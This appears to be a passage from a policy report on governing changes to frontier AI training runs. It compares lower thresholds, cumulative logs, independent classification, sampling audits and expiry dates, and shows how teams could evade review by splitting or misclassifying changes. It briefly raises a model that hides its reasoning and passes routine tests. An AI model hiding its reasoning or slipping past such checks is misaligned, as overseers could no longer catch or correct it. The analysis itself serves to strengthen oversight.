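AI coding tools have made this problem more pressing. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the programme's finding that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) warns that testing and change approval have to expand to handle the extra code, but it offers this as advice and doesn't test a method. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, reports that teams already feel this pressure on reviews.

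Review is more valuable for AI training than for most software. A bank usually notices when its payment system fails and can restore the old version, but a model that has learned to hide its reasoning may pass every routine test. DORA prefers review by a colleague on the same team, but that colleague may also want the run to finish on time.

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's tighter security requirements also caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. OpenAI says its newer safety requirements slow the release of models. Part of the delay was the two-week pause in RL training. That pause is a poor guide to how long a routine review would take, because OpenAI was also strengthening the security of its research environments.

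A 10^26 FLOP run that costs about $100 million and takes 100 days works out to about $1 million a day. If all work stopped for three days during each review, the four reviews in the worked example would cost about $12 million, and the two under the plain cumulative rule would cost about $6 million. The true cost should be lower, because the team can request an extension before the current training ends, and the chips can do other work during a review. This is harder when a change is urgent.

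### Five remedies compared

Each remedy deals with some of the changes in the worked example and misses others:

| Remedy | The four extensions | Grader and browser | The affiliate's work | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower per-change threshold | Missed if the team makes smaller parts | Missed | Missed if in small enough parts | More requests |
| Cumulative record | Caught | Seen only at the next review | Caught if the total follows the weights | A complete log |
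| Independent classification | Caught if the classifier keeps a total | Caught if logged | Caught if the affiliate's log counts | Somebody examines every change |
| Sampling audits | Probably caught | Often missed | Caught if the audit traces the weights | Skilled auditors |
| Expiry dates | Caught late | Caught late | Caught late, if the review traces the weights | Reviews of runs that haven't changed |

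**Lower thresholds.** A threshold of 5% would catch all four extensions as filed, but the team could get around it with six extensions of exactly 5% of the approved amount. No threshold above zero would catch the changes to the grader or the browser, and a threshold of zero would send every trivial addition to a reviewer. Lowering the threshold is probably the weakest of the five remedies, though it is the easiest to write into a rule.

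Keeping a running total of changes stops teams from splitting a large change into smaller ones to avoid an approval threshold, but it depends on an accurate log. 卜淑情 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what models do in RL training, evaluations and internal use, and for auditors to have enough access to check a safety case. Making the change log tamper-proof too would stop a team from editing it after a problem appeared.

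**Independent classification** addresses the conflict of interest that nearly all the cases share. Someone outside the team would decide whether a change is small, even if the team then made small changes without further review. The FCA's figures on emergency changes, which get a faster review, suggest why this could matter. Such changes made up 3–5% of all changes, but some firms gave that label to almost 20% of theirs. The FCA linked heavy use of the label to old computer systems, so it may reflect real emergencies, but that is hard to know without an independent check.

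Software could do much of the classification. DORA's 2019 report suggests automatic checks that block a change if it would raise computing costs above a set amount, even after a colleague has approved it. Because that limit applies to each change separately, a developer could get past it by splitting a large change into smaller ones. A better check for training runs would compare each job's settings with the approved ones and flag any new grader, tool or network connection. People would then need to examine only the flagged jobs. The check would miss changes that don't appear in the settings, such as new instructions to the people who write the training tasks.

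**Sampling audits.** An auditor could pick a random share of the changes that a developer has classified as small and examine each one closely. If the auditor examines a share *s* of them, the chance of picking at least one of *n* parts is

$$P = 1 - (1-s)^n$$

With a 20% sample, the chance that at least one part is audited is 59% for the four extensions and 99.9% for thirty smaller ones. Splitting a change therefore makes an audit more likely, whereas it helps a company avoid review under a per-change threshold. The auditor still needs a record of the other parts to recognise that the sampled one belongs to a larger change. A single misclassified change, such as the browser, has only a 20% chance of being sampled. That might deter a company if the penalty were large, but the audit would come after the model had already had access to the browser.

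**Expiry dates.** An approval could lapse after a fixed time, so that the developer has to show the reviewer the run's current state. This catches changes that were misclassified or never logged, as long as the reviewer examines the system as well as the paperwork. If approvals last 60 days, an unreported change made at a random time would go unreviewed for 30 days on average. The interval has to suit the work. The six-month limits in developers' policies and the EU's code are useful for models already in service, but a 100-day training run would end before the first six months were up.
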